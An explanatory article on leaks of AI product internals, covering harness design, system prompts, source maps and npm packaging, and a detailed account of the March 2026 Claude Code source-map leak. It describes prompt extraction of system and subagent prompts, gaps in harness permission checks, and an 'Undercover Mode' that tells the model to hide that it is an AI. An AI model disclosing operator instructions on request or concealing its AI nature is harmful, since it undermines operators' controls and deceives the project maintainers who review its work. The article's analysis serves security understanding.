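# Leaks of system prompts, source maps and deployment configuration in AI products

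## What an AI product consists of besides its weights

A commercial AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a trained model and the ordinary software and text around it. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Before anyone can use the weights, a company also needs a program for the user to open, written instructions for the model, descriptions of the functions the model may call, build files, access keys and settings. "Peripheral artifact" here means any such non-weight material. Peripheral artifacts become public against their owners' wishes in several ways, and what an outsider learns depends heavily on which artifact leaked.

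Coding assistants show the parts most clearly, because much of the product runs on the user's own computer and researchers have studied the source code of many of them. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compare eleven such systems and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around a model that assembles its input, runs its tools and checks its permissions. Anthropic uses the word the same way in the glossary for its coding assistant, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The term's boundaries are still a little loose, but *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for it and counts both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI as harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues put Codex at about 1.1 million lines of code. They attribute most of the code in production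 systems to safety, user experience and extensibility, and comparatively little to completing the task.

### One request, from the keyboard to the answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a login bug. The request first goes through the client program, which is stored on the programmer's computer. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can read its client. Rombaut (2026) had to leave Claude Code out of *Inside the Scaffold*, a study of thirteen coding agents, because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled binary and publishes no source repository. Users are meant to run that program, not read it, but a determined user can still examine the file on their machine.

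The harness then builds the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes a structured message with three main fields. One holds the instructions, which are part of the system prompt, the text an operator places before the user's messages to tell the model how to behave. Another holds the tool schemas, each of which describes a function the model may call and gives its name and parameters. The schema for Codex's command-line tool, for example, has parameters for the command, the working directory and a time limit. Some schemas come with the client, some come from OpenAI's own service (web search, for instance), and some come from outside tool servers the user has connected. The last field holds everything else, in this order: a description of what the assistant is allowed to do on the user's machine, the user's standing instructions, if any,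 the current folder, and the request about the login bug.

All of this goes into the context window, which is all the text a model reads when it produces an answer. The user's own words are a very small part of it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a Claude Code session with representative sizes, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models process):

| Text in the context window | Tokens | Where the original sits |
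|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Supplied by Claude Code |
| The model's notes from earlier sessions | 680 | A file on the user's disk |
| Facts about the machine and folder | 280 | Collected at startup |
| Names of connected tools | 120 | The connected tool servers |
| One-line descriptions of stored workflows | 450 | Workflow files |
| The user's personal instructions | 320 | The user's home folder |
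| The project's instructions | 1,800 | The project folder |
| The user's request | 45 | Typed by the user |

About 7,850 tokens load before the user's request, some 170 times its length, and none of them appear in the terminal. They are hidden context, which is everything in the context window that the user is not shown, including the system prompt, tool schemas and retrieved documents. Hidden context is not necessarily secret. It includes text that a company would rather keep private and text that would merely clutter the screen. The user can open the project's instructions in any text editor, and probably wrote them. Anthropic tells users "You never see it" about the system prompt, but it also documents an option to replace that prompt with their own.

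An AI product may also assemble its system prompt from several parts or keep different prompts for different models. Breunig (2026), in *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt*, shows that Claude Code builds its prompt from sections, some included only when a particular tool is on. Codex has a different prompt for each of several models, and their delivery has changed within the year. In January, Bolin described prompts that were stored in the public repository and shipped inside the client. By July, Barbaste and colleagues found that the client was refreshing them from an OpenAI server and keeping a bundled copy as a fallback. OpenAI can now change the instructions without releasing a new client, but the text still passes through the user's machine because the client puts it into the request.

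The client sends the request to the company's server with a credential (a key, token or password that grants access to a service). For Codex, the server arranges the pieces into the final prompt and adds a system message whose content the client does not control, so even a complete copy of the Codex client would lack that message. The model also runs on the server side. Its weights stay with whoever operates the server, and by design users cannot read them.

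The model's output is either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something such as open a file. The harness determines whether the request is carried out. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt can shape what the model attempts, but they cannot change what the harness allows. Claude Code checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it, and applies the first one that matches. A rule that denies a whole tool also removes that tool from the model's context, so two users with different settings also have different hidden context. The rules are stored in settings files. A team can share a settings file through its code repository, where every colleague can read it, and an employer can impose rules that users cannot override.

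These checks have gaps. A rule about shell commands matches the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that it is not a security boundary around the program the command starts. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* guide notes that the assistant can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or the command line, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, but tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails.

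If the check passes, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer for the user. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine, so if a tool opens a file containing a password, the password may end up in the session record too. Codex also keeps one item that the user cannot read, an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the client stores and sends back and only OpenAI's server decrypts. This works because the client only has to carry the reasoning, so it would not work for instructions that the client has to assemble itself.

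All these steps depend on the deployment configuration, the settings a product runs with: model names, service addresses, access rules and feature flags. A feature flag turns part of a product on or off without a new release. Some of the configuration is stored on the user's disk and some on the company's servers, where only its staff are supposed to have access.

### Three ways out

Some artifacts have to reach the user's machine for the product to work. Anthropic's developer kits, for example, bundle a native Claude Code binary because the program has to run where the developer's files are. If a client is open source, its contents are already public and cannot be leaked. *PEEK* (2026), a study of agents that handle long contexts, reprints the default Codex system prompt from the public client in an appendix. A leak by shipping happens when a company deliberately distributes a program that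 contains something the company meant to keep private, such as readable source code or a key.

Material leaked this way is exact, and it can include parts that were never enabled for customers. The Claude Code analysis by Barbaste and colleagues uses a source snapshot that circulated after an exposure in March 2026. In the snapshot, they found numerical limits on the length of the model's messages. These limits were an experiment that applied only in Anthropic's internal builds, while the builds for outside users gave the model looser guidance in words. Someone questioning the public product about its instructions would have had no reason to come across those limits.

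Another route is a server left open, where an operator makes a database, storage folder or settings file reachable over the internet without a login. Anyone who finds the address can read it. Because this route doesn't involve the client, it can expose data that never reaches a user's machine, such as other customers' stored conversations or the keys the company's systems use to access one another.

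The remaining route, prompt extraction, needs no misplaced file. An outsider recovers a system prompt, word for word or in substance, by querying the model. This is possible because instructions must be in the context window to have any effect, and the model can repeat what is there. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that a single direct, undisguised request got the main agent in Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to disclose its system prompt. The agent then extracted the prompts of its subagents, the helpers to which it delegates work. The recovered text included a strict read-only rule for the subagent that explores files and a list of forbidden operations for the one that runs commands.

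Extraction is more limited than the other two routes. It produces the model's rendering of the text, which an outsider has to check against other evidence before treating it as a copy. It also reaches only what is in the context window, which doesn't include the source code of the permission check or the credential in the request header unless someone has pasted them into a prompt.

### Four kinds of content, often in one file

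The terms "system prompt leak" and "source leak" describe where the leaked material was stored, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. It helps to sort the material into four kinds.

*Credentials* are the most urgent kind of leak because a leaked key works immediately for anyone who holds it. The owner can revoke the key, but the other kinds of leaked material can't be revoked because they consist of knowledge.

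*Rules that constrain the model* tell it what not to do. Findings on whether coding assistants' prompts contain rules against misuse seem to conflict. Barbaste and colleagues found no explicit language for refusing harmful requests in any of their eleven systems, and concluded that the vendors rely on the model's training and provider-side checks to prevent misuse. However, the prompt that *Just Ask* recovered from Claude Code has a passage that permits authorized security testing and rejects destructive techniques and attacks on the software supply chain. The versions may have differed, or Barbaste and colleagues may classify such a passage as operational risk. In either case, a rule in a prompt depends on the model following it, whereas a permission rule in the harness still works after it becomes public.

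*Descriptions of what the model can do* include the tool schemas and the instructions for using them. Much of this is already in public manuals, and it is not always true. According to a tool description in OpenCode, an open-source assistant, any attempt to edit an unread file would fail, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code. They call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism", and a leaked prompt is therefore an unreliable specification of the product.

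*Plans for unreleased products* appear as names of unannounced models or as finished features disabled by a flag. They interest competitors and journalists more than attackers, and they are weak evidence of what a company will release. Flags can be temporary. One in Codex briefly controlled how the assistant attributed its code commits, but it was no longer used by July 2026.

One file can hold credentials, rules, capabilities and plans because programmers usually organize files by what the software needs at a given moment rather than by sensitivity. The configuration file that Bolin describes for Codex can contain instructions for the model, a list of tool servers, the address of the model service and the settings for authenticating to it. If someone writes a key into those settings and adds the name of an unannounced model, the file contains all four kinds of information. A compiled client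 contains even more, because the build process merges many source files into one program, including any prompts and flags written in them.

### What the leaked material lacks

Neither a client program nor a system prompt contains the model's weights. The products described here call their models over a network, so even a perfect copy of everything on the user's side would not include the model. Somebody with the full source of a harness can study it, imitate it or connect it to another model; the Codex client already accepts any service that implements the same interface. But without the weights, they cannot run the original model on their own computers.

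Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal research system, has a harness of roughly 100 lines, yet its developers report scores on a standard software-repair test in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues caution that such scores are self-reported and come from different models at different dates, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that on such tasks a good part of the ability comes from the weights, and that a leaked harness without a comparable model would do much less than the product it came from.

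A leaked credential comes closest to giving an outsider the model itself. Someone with a valid key can use the original model through the provider's service, at the key owner's expense, until somebody notices and revokes the key, but the weights stay on the server.

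## How a source map gives away source code

A source map is a debugging file that links compressed program code to the original source code. An outsider who has one can read a client program that the company meant people only to run. Claude Code's source leaked this way both times. This kind of leak comes from the ordinary way programmers publish JavaScript, the language of web pages and many command-line tools, so it isn't specific to AI.

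### Why published code is hard to read

Programmers write a large application as hundreds or thousands of files, often in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that browsers can't run directly. A build tool called a bundler translates these files and merges them into one or a few. According to Bun, which makes one such tool, a single outside library may consist of hundreds of files, and loading each with its own request would be far too slow.

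The build tool can then minify the bundle, which means shrinking it without changing what it does. Bun can remove spaces and line breaks, rewrite statements in shorter equivalent forms, and give local variables and functions shorter names. Minifiers typically strip comments too, as tsdown's *Minification* describes. Minification is meant to make the program smaller and faster, but it also makes the code harder to read. A function that its programmer named `checkPermission` may end up as `a` in the middle of a very long line.

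Bundled code is also hard for the company's own developers to debug. When the program crashes on a customer's machine, the error report gives the position of the failure in the bundle, such as line 1, column 48,213. Without a source map, errors from the released program can only point to bundled code, according to *Devtool* in the documentation for the bundler Rspack. A map lets the developers translate the position into a file and line they recognize, so the company has a good reason to generate maps for the builds it ships.

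### Inside the file

Joseph Schorr created the first version of the format for a Google debugging tool, and Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2024) made it a formal standard. A map is a JSON file, meaning plain text arranged in named fields. Suppose a file called `help.js` contains this function:

```
function help() { // temporary wording
  return "Answer in one sentence."
}
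```

A minifier could reduce it to one line:

```
function help(){return"Answer in one sentence."}
```

A simplified map for that line would look like this:

```
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["help.js"],
  "sourcesContent": ["function help() { // temporary wording\n  return \"Answer in one sentence.\"\n}"],
  "names": [],
  "mappings": "AAAA,gBACE"
}
```

The `version` is always 3. The `sources` field lists the original files, and a real application may have thousands. The `sourcesContent` field holds their text in the same order. The `names` field lists the original names of variables and functions, so that a debugger can show `checkPermission` where the bundle has `a`. It is empty here because the minifier renamed nothing.

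The `mappings` field connects positions in the output to positions in the sources. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026), the current draft of the standard, uses semicolons to separate lines of the output and commas to separate segments within a line. A segment usually has four numbers: the column in the output, the source file, the line in that file and the column in that line. An optional fifth number selects an entry from `names`. Counting starts at zero. To keep the numbers small, each one records the change since the previous segment, but the output column resets on each new output line.

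The first segment, `AAAA`, stands for four zeros, so the start of the output corresponds to the start of `help.js`. The segments are encoded in base64 VLQ (variable-length quantity), which uses 64 characters for the values 0 to 63. A value of 32 or more means that the number continues in the next character, so the decoder subtracts 32 and adds the next character's value multiplied by 32. In the second segment, `gBACE`, the letter g has the value 32 and B has the value 1, so `gB` gives 0 + 1 × 32 = 32. The last binary digit of the result holds the sign, 0 for positive and 1 for negative, and removing it halves 32 to 16. The other three letters are each a complete number.

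| Characters | Base64 values | Combined | After removing the sign digit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gB` | 32, 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 columns further in the output |
| `A` | 0 | 0 | 0 | The same source file |
| `C` | 2 | 2 | 1 | One line down |
| `E` | 4 | 4 | 2 | Two columns along |

The word `return` begins at column 16 of the minified line. In `help.js`, it begins on the second line, after two spaces.

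The encoding only saves space, and any browser's developer tools can decode it, even though it looks like a cipher. In tests on Google Calendar, it halved the size of maps compared with the previous version of the format.

When `sourcesContent` is filled in, the file contains the original source code as plain strings, which can be read without decoding the mappings. In the example, all of `help.js` is readable in any text editor, including the comment that the minifier removed. The mappings are needed only to match a position in the bundle with a position in the source.

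The field is optional. TC39's *Source Map*, an earlier draft from the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, describes it as useful when the original files can't be hosted anywhere. But build tools commonly fill it in. The bundler Rolldown includes the original text unless a developer turns on an option to exclude it, as Rolldown's *sourcemapExcludeSources* explains, and Rspack has a separate "nosources" setting. A map without the text is a much smaller leak, though it still contains the original file names and folder structure. A file named after an unannounced feature would reveal that the feature exists.

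### Apple's App Store website

A comment at the end of the program file, or a header that the web server sends with the file, gives the browser the source map's address. If the map is on the same public server, anybody who visits the site can download it.

Mendes (2025) reported in *Apple accidentally leaks new web App Store front-end source code* that Apple had launched a new web version of its App Store in early November 2025 with source maps still switched on. Within hours, a GitHub user called rxliuli had saved the site's files with a browser extension and posted them. They included the complete TypeScript source of the front end (the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser) and the code that calls Apple's services. Mendes saw no immediate security or privacy risk. heise online's *Apple puts entire App Store on the web* left open whether security problems could follow. The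 press accounts rely largely on rxliuli's description, but the copyright complaint that got the code removed supports it, because such a complaint asserts ownership.

By 8 November, GitHub had taken down the repository and its forks, which are copies that other users make on the site. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the takedown covered a network of 8,270 repositories, though it is a small outlet and the only one of these to give a number. GitHub can remove a whole network at once if it has more than 100 repositories and the complainant states that most of them infringe, so the figure counts copies on GitHub and is a poor measure of how many people read the code. It also excludes copies that people had saved on their own computers, which the takedown could not remove.

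Publishing a source map by mistake exposes much more of what makes the product work when the product is a coding assistant rather than an online shop. The assistant's client contains the harness, while the shop's front end mostly displays pages and gives competitors little to work with.

### From the build folder to a public package

Developers often distribute JavaScript command-line tools through npm, a public registry where programmers download packages. A source map can get through at several points between the developer's folder and the registry.

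The first is the build tool's default. Bun generates a map only if a developer asks for one, and Vite (*Build Options*) and Rspack also leave production maps off by default. Not all tools do this. In the forum thread *How to disable generating the code source maps on production build*, a developer using the Ionic framework found maps in a production build and asked how to turn them off. Many teams also turn maps on deliberately so they can read their error reports.

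Those teams can choose a "hidden" map, a separate file that the bundle does not point to. webpack's *Devtool* recommends it for error reporting. If the file is public, though, its address is easy to guess, because by convention a map has the same name as the program file with `.map` added. Rspack advises uploading the map to an error-monitoring service with access controls and keeping it off public servers. The build tool can also write an "inline" map into the program file itself. Rules about which files to publish can't keep an inline map out, because the program file has to ship.

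The next step is choosing which files in the package folder to publish. npm's *Developers* guide warns that "pretty much everything in that folder will be exposed by default." npm skips some files automatically, and the guide's examples of these include version-control folders and debugging logs, but not source maps. A developer can exclude more files by listing them in `.npmignore`. If that file does not exist, npm uses `.gitignore`, which lists the files the developer keeps out of the code repository.

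npm does not combine `.gitignore` and `.npmignore`, so it is easy to publish a file by mistake. Baldwin's *Publishing what you mean to publish* describes a developer who has a sensitive settings file in `.gitignore` and then creates an empty `.npmignore`. npm then uses only the empty list, and the next release includes the settings file. Baldwin reviewed the registry for security problems and found passwords, access tokens and credit card numbers in public packages.

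Baldwin considers it far safer to list the files to include in the `files` field of the package's description. At the time, about 57,000 of roughly half a million public packages did so. But the list can name a whole folder, and a bundler normally writes the map beside the program, so listing the output folder includes the map too. Excluding the map in the top-level `.npmignore` may not help, because that file does not override `files` under the rules in the *package.json* documentation for an older version of npm.

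One missing exclusion rule can be enough to leak the source code. A team turns on maps for its error reports, the bundler writes `cli.js` and `cli.js.map` into the same folder, nobody excludes the second file, and npm publishes both. This can expose far more than accidentally publishing one source file would, because a map covers everything that went into the bundle. If the bundle is the entire client and the map's `sourcesContent` is filled in, the map contains the client's entire source. The program still works normally, so customers are unlikely to complain, and the team will only notice if a person or an automatic check inspects the package before release.

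### Why deleting the release doesn't undo it

npm lets a developer withdraw a new package within 72 hours, provided that no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must have no dependents, a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. A popular product would fail the last test immediately. The company could still ask npm to remove the package as a copyright infringement, or mark the release as deprecated, but people can go on downloading a deprecated release. Publishing a corrected version doesn't replace the old one either, because every release has its own permanent number.

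Deleting a release from npm also gives the company no control over copies held elsewhere. Baldwin warns that registry mirrors and other third parties replicate a package as soon as a developer publishes it. Some, such as the independent delivery network jsDelivr, serve individual files from inside packages. Baldwin advises treating published secrets as compromised and replacing them, but a company can't replace leaked source code the way it can replace a password.

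### What a reader gets without a map

Even without a source map, minified code can reveal a program's prompts and messages. A minifier can rename variables because the program runs the same whatever they are called, but it can't reword the string constants that hold messages the program displays or instructions it sends to a model. Keeping a prompt in a separate file doesn't help if the program imports that file. Bun, for example, copies the contents of imported text files into the bundle as strings, and does the same with the data in imported settings files. It also has an option that replaces references to environment variables, where developers often keep keys, with their actual values.

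Many of the program's names also remain readable after minification. According to makandra's *Minifying object properties in JavaScript files*, minifiers by default leave the names of object properties alone, because renaming them can break the program. Even deleting a space could in principle change what a JavaScript program does, because the program can read the text of its own functions, as *JavaScript minification* (2019) points out. A tool schema stays readable too, because it consists largely of property names and strings and has to reach the model intact.

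If a company puts its system prompt in the client, anyone can find it by searching the file, with or without a source map. The program's logic is harder to recover. An outsider can work out from minified code how a permission check behaves, but has to do so without the comments, meaningful function names and division into files that a source map would restore.

A map can also contain code that isn't in the product. Bundlers remove code that can never run, such as a branch for employees in a build for customers. `sourcesContent` holds the files as they were before the build, so it still includes the removed branch if the branch's file went into the bundle. A file that the bundler dropped entirely would probably be missing from the map. Removed branches that remained in a map may explain why the Claude Code snapshot that Barbaste and colleagues studied included message limits that applied only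 in Anthropic's internal builds.

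## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code. Version 2.1.88 of the product's npm package contained a source map, which gave outsiders about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in some 1,900 files. The leak exposed the harness but not the weights of the Claude model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Developers began posting analyses the same day, many of which mixed findings from the code with guesses about Anthropic's plans.

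### Release, discovery and withdrawal

The source map was a 59.8 MB file called `cli.js.map`. According to VentureBeat (2026), Chaofan Shou announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, with a link to an archive of the code. Shou was an intern at a blockchain company, which VentureBeat identifies as Solayer Labs and NDTV as Fuzzland. Claw Times, citing The Hacker News, reports that the post reached more than 28.8 million views.

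Most accounts date the release to 31 March, but *Inside Claude Code* gives 30 March. Time zones may explain the difference. Shou posted at 1:23 a.m. California time, so a release only an hour and a half earlier would have fallen on 30 March there.

Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the release from npm, and PiunikaWeb (2026) notes that the version numbers now skip from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89.

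Some accounts of the leak are confusing because an unrelated attack happened on the same day. Between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a library that Claude Code depends on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) warns that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during those hours may have downloaded a program that gives attackers remote access. The attackers did not need the leaked source for this, and that period ended almost five hours before Shou's post.

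### How the map got into the package

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. No published account contradicts this. Anthropic itself sent the file to everyone who downloaded the release, so nobody had to break into its systems. However, the statement describes only the cause of the leak, and a packaging error can expose as much code as a break-in.

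Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the deployment process had a few manual steps and the team had done one of them incorrectly. According to PiunikaWeb, he said the team was adding automation and more checks. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that somebody seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them, which would mean the safeguards lacked a working check for a 60 MB source map.

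Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* attributes the leak to an `.npmignore` file that failed to exclude source maps, and adds that Bun, the build tool, generates maps by default. InfoQ makes the same claim about Bun, but according to Bun's own documentation, developers have to request maps. Other commentators suspected a known bug in Bun. According to AkitaOnRails (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected a development server for websites, which Claude Code does not use. Most likely, then, somebody at Anthropic had turned maps on, perhaps to make error reports readable, and the step that should have kept the map out of the package failed. Cherny does not say in his published remarks which step it was.

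### Inside the map or in cloud storage

Accounts also disagree about where the source code was. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Martin likewise writes in *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps* that the map listed files in a publicly accessible storage bucket. Two accounts by developers who examined the leak, kuber.studio's *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* and Alex Kim's *The Claude Code Source Leak*, instead describe a map that itself contained the full source. kuber.studio adds that this included every comment. Trend Micro names the field that held the source, `sourcesContent`.

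Both accounts can be true. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* says that the map included the code and also referred to an archive in storage. The evidence that the map contained the code is stronger because it comes from people who worked with the file. The map's size is also consistent with this, since 59.8 MB is about 117 bytes per line of source, which is plenty of room for the text. The evidence for the archive is weaker than the number of reports suggests, because NodeSource and AkitaOnRails both rely on The Register for that claim.

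If the archive was in the storage bucket, withdrawing the npm package would not have cut off access to the code. Anyone with the address could still have downloaded it until Anthropic also closed the bucket.

### Takedown notices and the number of copies

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. It applied the same rule about large networks of forks as in the App Store case, so Anthropic did not need to send a notice for each repository. Some commentators counted each repository as a separate notice, including Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

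The takedown also affected developers who had copied nothing from the leak. Some of the disabled repositories were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains documentation and examples. One developer's fork contained only an edit to a skill, a stored workflow for the assistant. Cherny said this was unintentional and Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. The company then reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a repost of a PCMag report.

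Press counts of the copies range from about 2,000 to more than 80,000. NDTV reported 1,900 forks within hours of the discovery. *Inside Claude Code* later put the number above 40,000, and wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* put it above 41,500. Claw Times, again citing The Hacker News, reported 82,000 forks for a single repository. The counts differ partly because they were made at different times.

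The takedown figures do not show how many copies were made. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* treats the number of removals as the number of clones, but GitHub had removed some legitimate repositories and missed any copies outside the network. The reduced request covers only the 97 repositories that Anthropic still wanted GitHub to remove. "Tens of thousands of forks" is a fair summary of the later reports, but as with the App Store code, the number of forks is weak evidence of how many people read the files.

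### The exposure of 2025

Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in February 2025. Anthropic responded by removing that version from npm and deleting the source map, according to NDTV. InfoQ calls the 2026 leak "reportedly the third instance" of this kind of error, but mentions only "earlier versions in 2025" and does not identify a separate third case.

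Anthropic sent GitHub two copyright notices dated 10 March 2025 about outsiders' use of the early code. In one, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to remove a repository and its forks, and GitHub applied the request to 438 repositories. In the other, Anthropic (2025) complained about OpenAGI, a coding assistant whose developer openly described it as built from TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package, with the login requirement removed. GitHub applied that notice to 15 repositories.

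Within weeks, a developer had turned the leaked client into a separate tool. The developer said it still needed an Anthropic API key (a credential for the company's model service), so every answer came from Anthropic's model.

### How the harness works

The 2026 leak showed in detail how a commercial coding assistant handles a limited context window. VentureBeat and *Inside Claude Code* both describe a three-tier memory. The first tier is an index file, `MEMORY.md`, which the harness always loads. Each line is about 150 characters long and gives the location of a piece of information, not the information itself. The second tier consists of topic files with the actual notes, which the harness loads only when the model needs them. The third consists of records of past sessions, which the agent can search for particular text but the harness never loads in full.

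The agent updates the index only after successfully writing the corresponding file, so a failed write does not leave a misleading entry. The instructions also tell the model to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the project's code. *Inside Claude Code* claims that this structure resolves all conflicts between memory and the files. The source code cannot establish that because it shows only what Anthropic designed, and the instruction to check memory suggests that its programmers expected some notes to be wrong.

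When a conversation grows too long, the harness compresses it in three stages. It first shortens stored tool results. As the conversation approaches the limit, the harness writes a structured summary of up to 20,000 tokens. Finally, it compresses the whole conversation, then puts back recently used files (up to 5,000 tokens each), current plans and relevant skills. A competitor could learn the general idea by using the product for long enough, but the exact limits and the order of the stages would be much harder to work out.

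The leak also exposed the permission system. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in their snapshot, and other readers give similar totals. According to *Inside Claude Code*, each tool has its own module and permission check. VentureBeat reports more than 2,500 lines of code for validating shell commands alone. These checks run in the harness, so they kept working after the leak, but outsiders could now read them and look for mistakes.

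According to pete-builds (2026), a machine-compiled digest of press reports, the security firm Adversa AI reported a flaw in Claude Code's permission checks a few days later. The digest says that researchers found the flaw by analyzing the leaked source. The minified program that customers already had contained the same checks, so the leak more likely saved the researchers work than made the discovery possible.

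The prompts and tool definitions were the least new part of the leak, since they were already readable in the minified program. InfoQ quotes a commenter who wrote of the whole leak that "anyone who really wanted that already had it", and Axios reports that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code. InfoQ itself, however, considers the annotated source a qualitatively different level of exposure.

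Readable code made it easy to find things that few people would have looked for. Scientific American describes code that appears to scan the user's prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user was unhappy. The client's code can show that it records such an event, but not what Anthropic does with the records. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the source for the names of outside companies and found more than 120, spread across six parts of the product. Some of these entries affect how a company's tool appears to the user, for example whether its output is collapsed or fills the screen with raw data.

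### Unreleased features

The most widely reported finds were features that customers could not use. The largest was KAIROS, a mode in which Claude Code would run in the background and act without waiting for a request. VentureBeat counts more than 150 mentions of it in the leaked code. Trend Micro reports that the code lets it block other work for at most 15 seconds per cycle.

While the user is idle, autoDream, a process associated with KAIROS, would start a subagent to review the stored notes, merge duplicates and remove contradictions. Other flags covered a voice interface, a planner called ULTRAPLAN that would send demanding tasks to the cloud, and BUDDY, an animated pet with statistics such as "chaos" and "snark".

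These features existed as code, but customers did not have them because, according to *Inside Claude Code*, their flags were set to "false" when Anthropic built the public version. Axios reported that a company spokesperson said dozens of flags covered capabilities that appeared fully built but had not shipped. Techzine says that KAIROS, as a product, "does not yet exist". These accounts are compatible, since a company can finish most of the code for a feature and never release it.

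Axios calls the flags a roadmap for competitors, and a commenter on Hacker News argues that they matter more than the code because a company can rewrite code but "can't un-leak a roadmap." The worry is reasonable, but "roadmap" overstates what the flags reveal. They don't give priorities or dates, and they mix serious projects with experiments and jokes. They can also be out of date; one capability on Axios' list, controlling Claude Code from a phone or another browser, had already been rolled out. KAIROS does show that Anthropic had put substantial work into a background agent by March 2026.

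### Model names and error rates

The source contained several internal codenames, which readers interpreted differently. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* is more careful than most accounts about which interpretations are speculation.

| Name | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| Capybara | A variant of Claude 4.6 (VentureBeat); another name for Mythos (Engineer's Codex) |
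| Fennec | Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat); researchers' speculation (Engineer's Codex) |
| Numbat | An upcoming model, from a comment about code to remove at its launch (Engineer's Codex) |
| Tengu | A model (VentureBeat); the Claude Code project itself (Trend Micro) |

Nolan reported that a draft blog post Anthropic had exposed days earlier used both Capybara and Mythos as names for one new model, larger and more capable than Opus. This evidence from outside the code supports the second reading, although it does not explain why other readers connected Capybara with Claude 4.6. Paz went further and predicted that Anthropic would release a fast and a slow version, and that the model would be the most advanced on the market, but codenames and context-window settings cannot establish that.

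Comments in the code also put the false-claims rate of Capybara version 8 at 29–30 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for version 4. VentureBeat calls this a regression and suggests that competitors could use the numbers as a benchmark for the best current agents. *Inside Claude Code* infers that Anthropic had tuned the newer version to jump to conclusions.

The figures suggest that Anthropic had measured a problem and was working on it, but they are hard to use for anything else because the reports do not say what counted as a false claim, which tasks the model was doing or how many answers Anthropic checked. If the later version was given harder tests, the rate could have risen without the model getting worse. Another company could not compare its model with these numbers unless it knew how to run the same test.

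### Decoys for imitators

Some of the leaked code was meant to make Claude Code harder to imitate. Competitors can train their own models on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Trend Micro reports that the code included a mechanism for inserting fake tool definitions into the traffic between the client and Anthropic's service. If a competitor recorded that traffic and trained on it, its model could learn to call tools that do not exist. pete-builds lists a second measure, which gives outside callers only summaries of the model's reasoning.

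This shows that Anthropic took distillation seriously enough to build defences against it, but not that the decoys ever made a competitor's model worse. The decoys also depend more on secrecy than a permission check does, because a competitor who knows about them can try to filter them out of the training data.

### Undercover Mode

The most controversial find was a file of about 90 lines called `undercover.ts`. It adds instructions to the prompt when Claude Code works in a public repository. The instructions include "You are operating UNDERCOVER" and "Do not blow your cover." The model must not mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers, Anthropic's internal Slack channels, the name Claude Code or the fact that it is an AI.

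Trend Micro says the purpose is to prevent accidental disclosures when Anthropic's staff contribute to public projects. The ban on mentioning codenames and Slack channels fits that purpose, since ordinary customers have no such secrets to reveal. A Hacker News commenter makes this point and adds that any user could already turn off the line that credits Claude Code as a co-author.

But protecting codenames does not require a ban on admitting to being an AI. Scientific American notes that the ban makes the resulting code look entirely human-written. Kim called the feature "a one-way door" because a setting can force it on but none can force it off. People who maintain public projects may want to know whether they are reviewing a machine's work, whatever the company's reasons for hiding it.

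VentureBeat concludes that Anthropic uses Claude Code for "stealth" contributions to open-source projects. The code makes that plausible, since whoever wrote these instructions presumably planned to use them, but the file does not record any contributions. Showing how often Anthropic's employees contributed this way would require identifying the code changes, which is difficult because the mode removes the usual signs. *Inside Claude Code* is more cautious and says only that the feature "may" let Anthropic test unannounced models in public without revealing them.

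### Malware that used the leak's name

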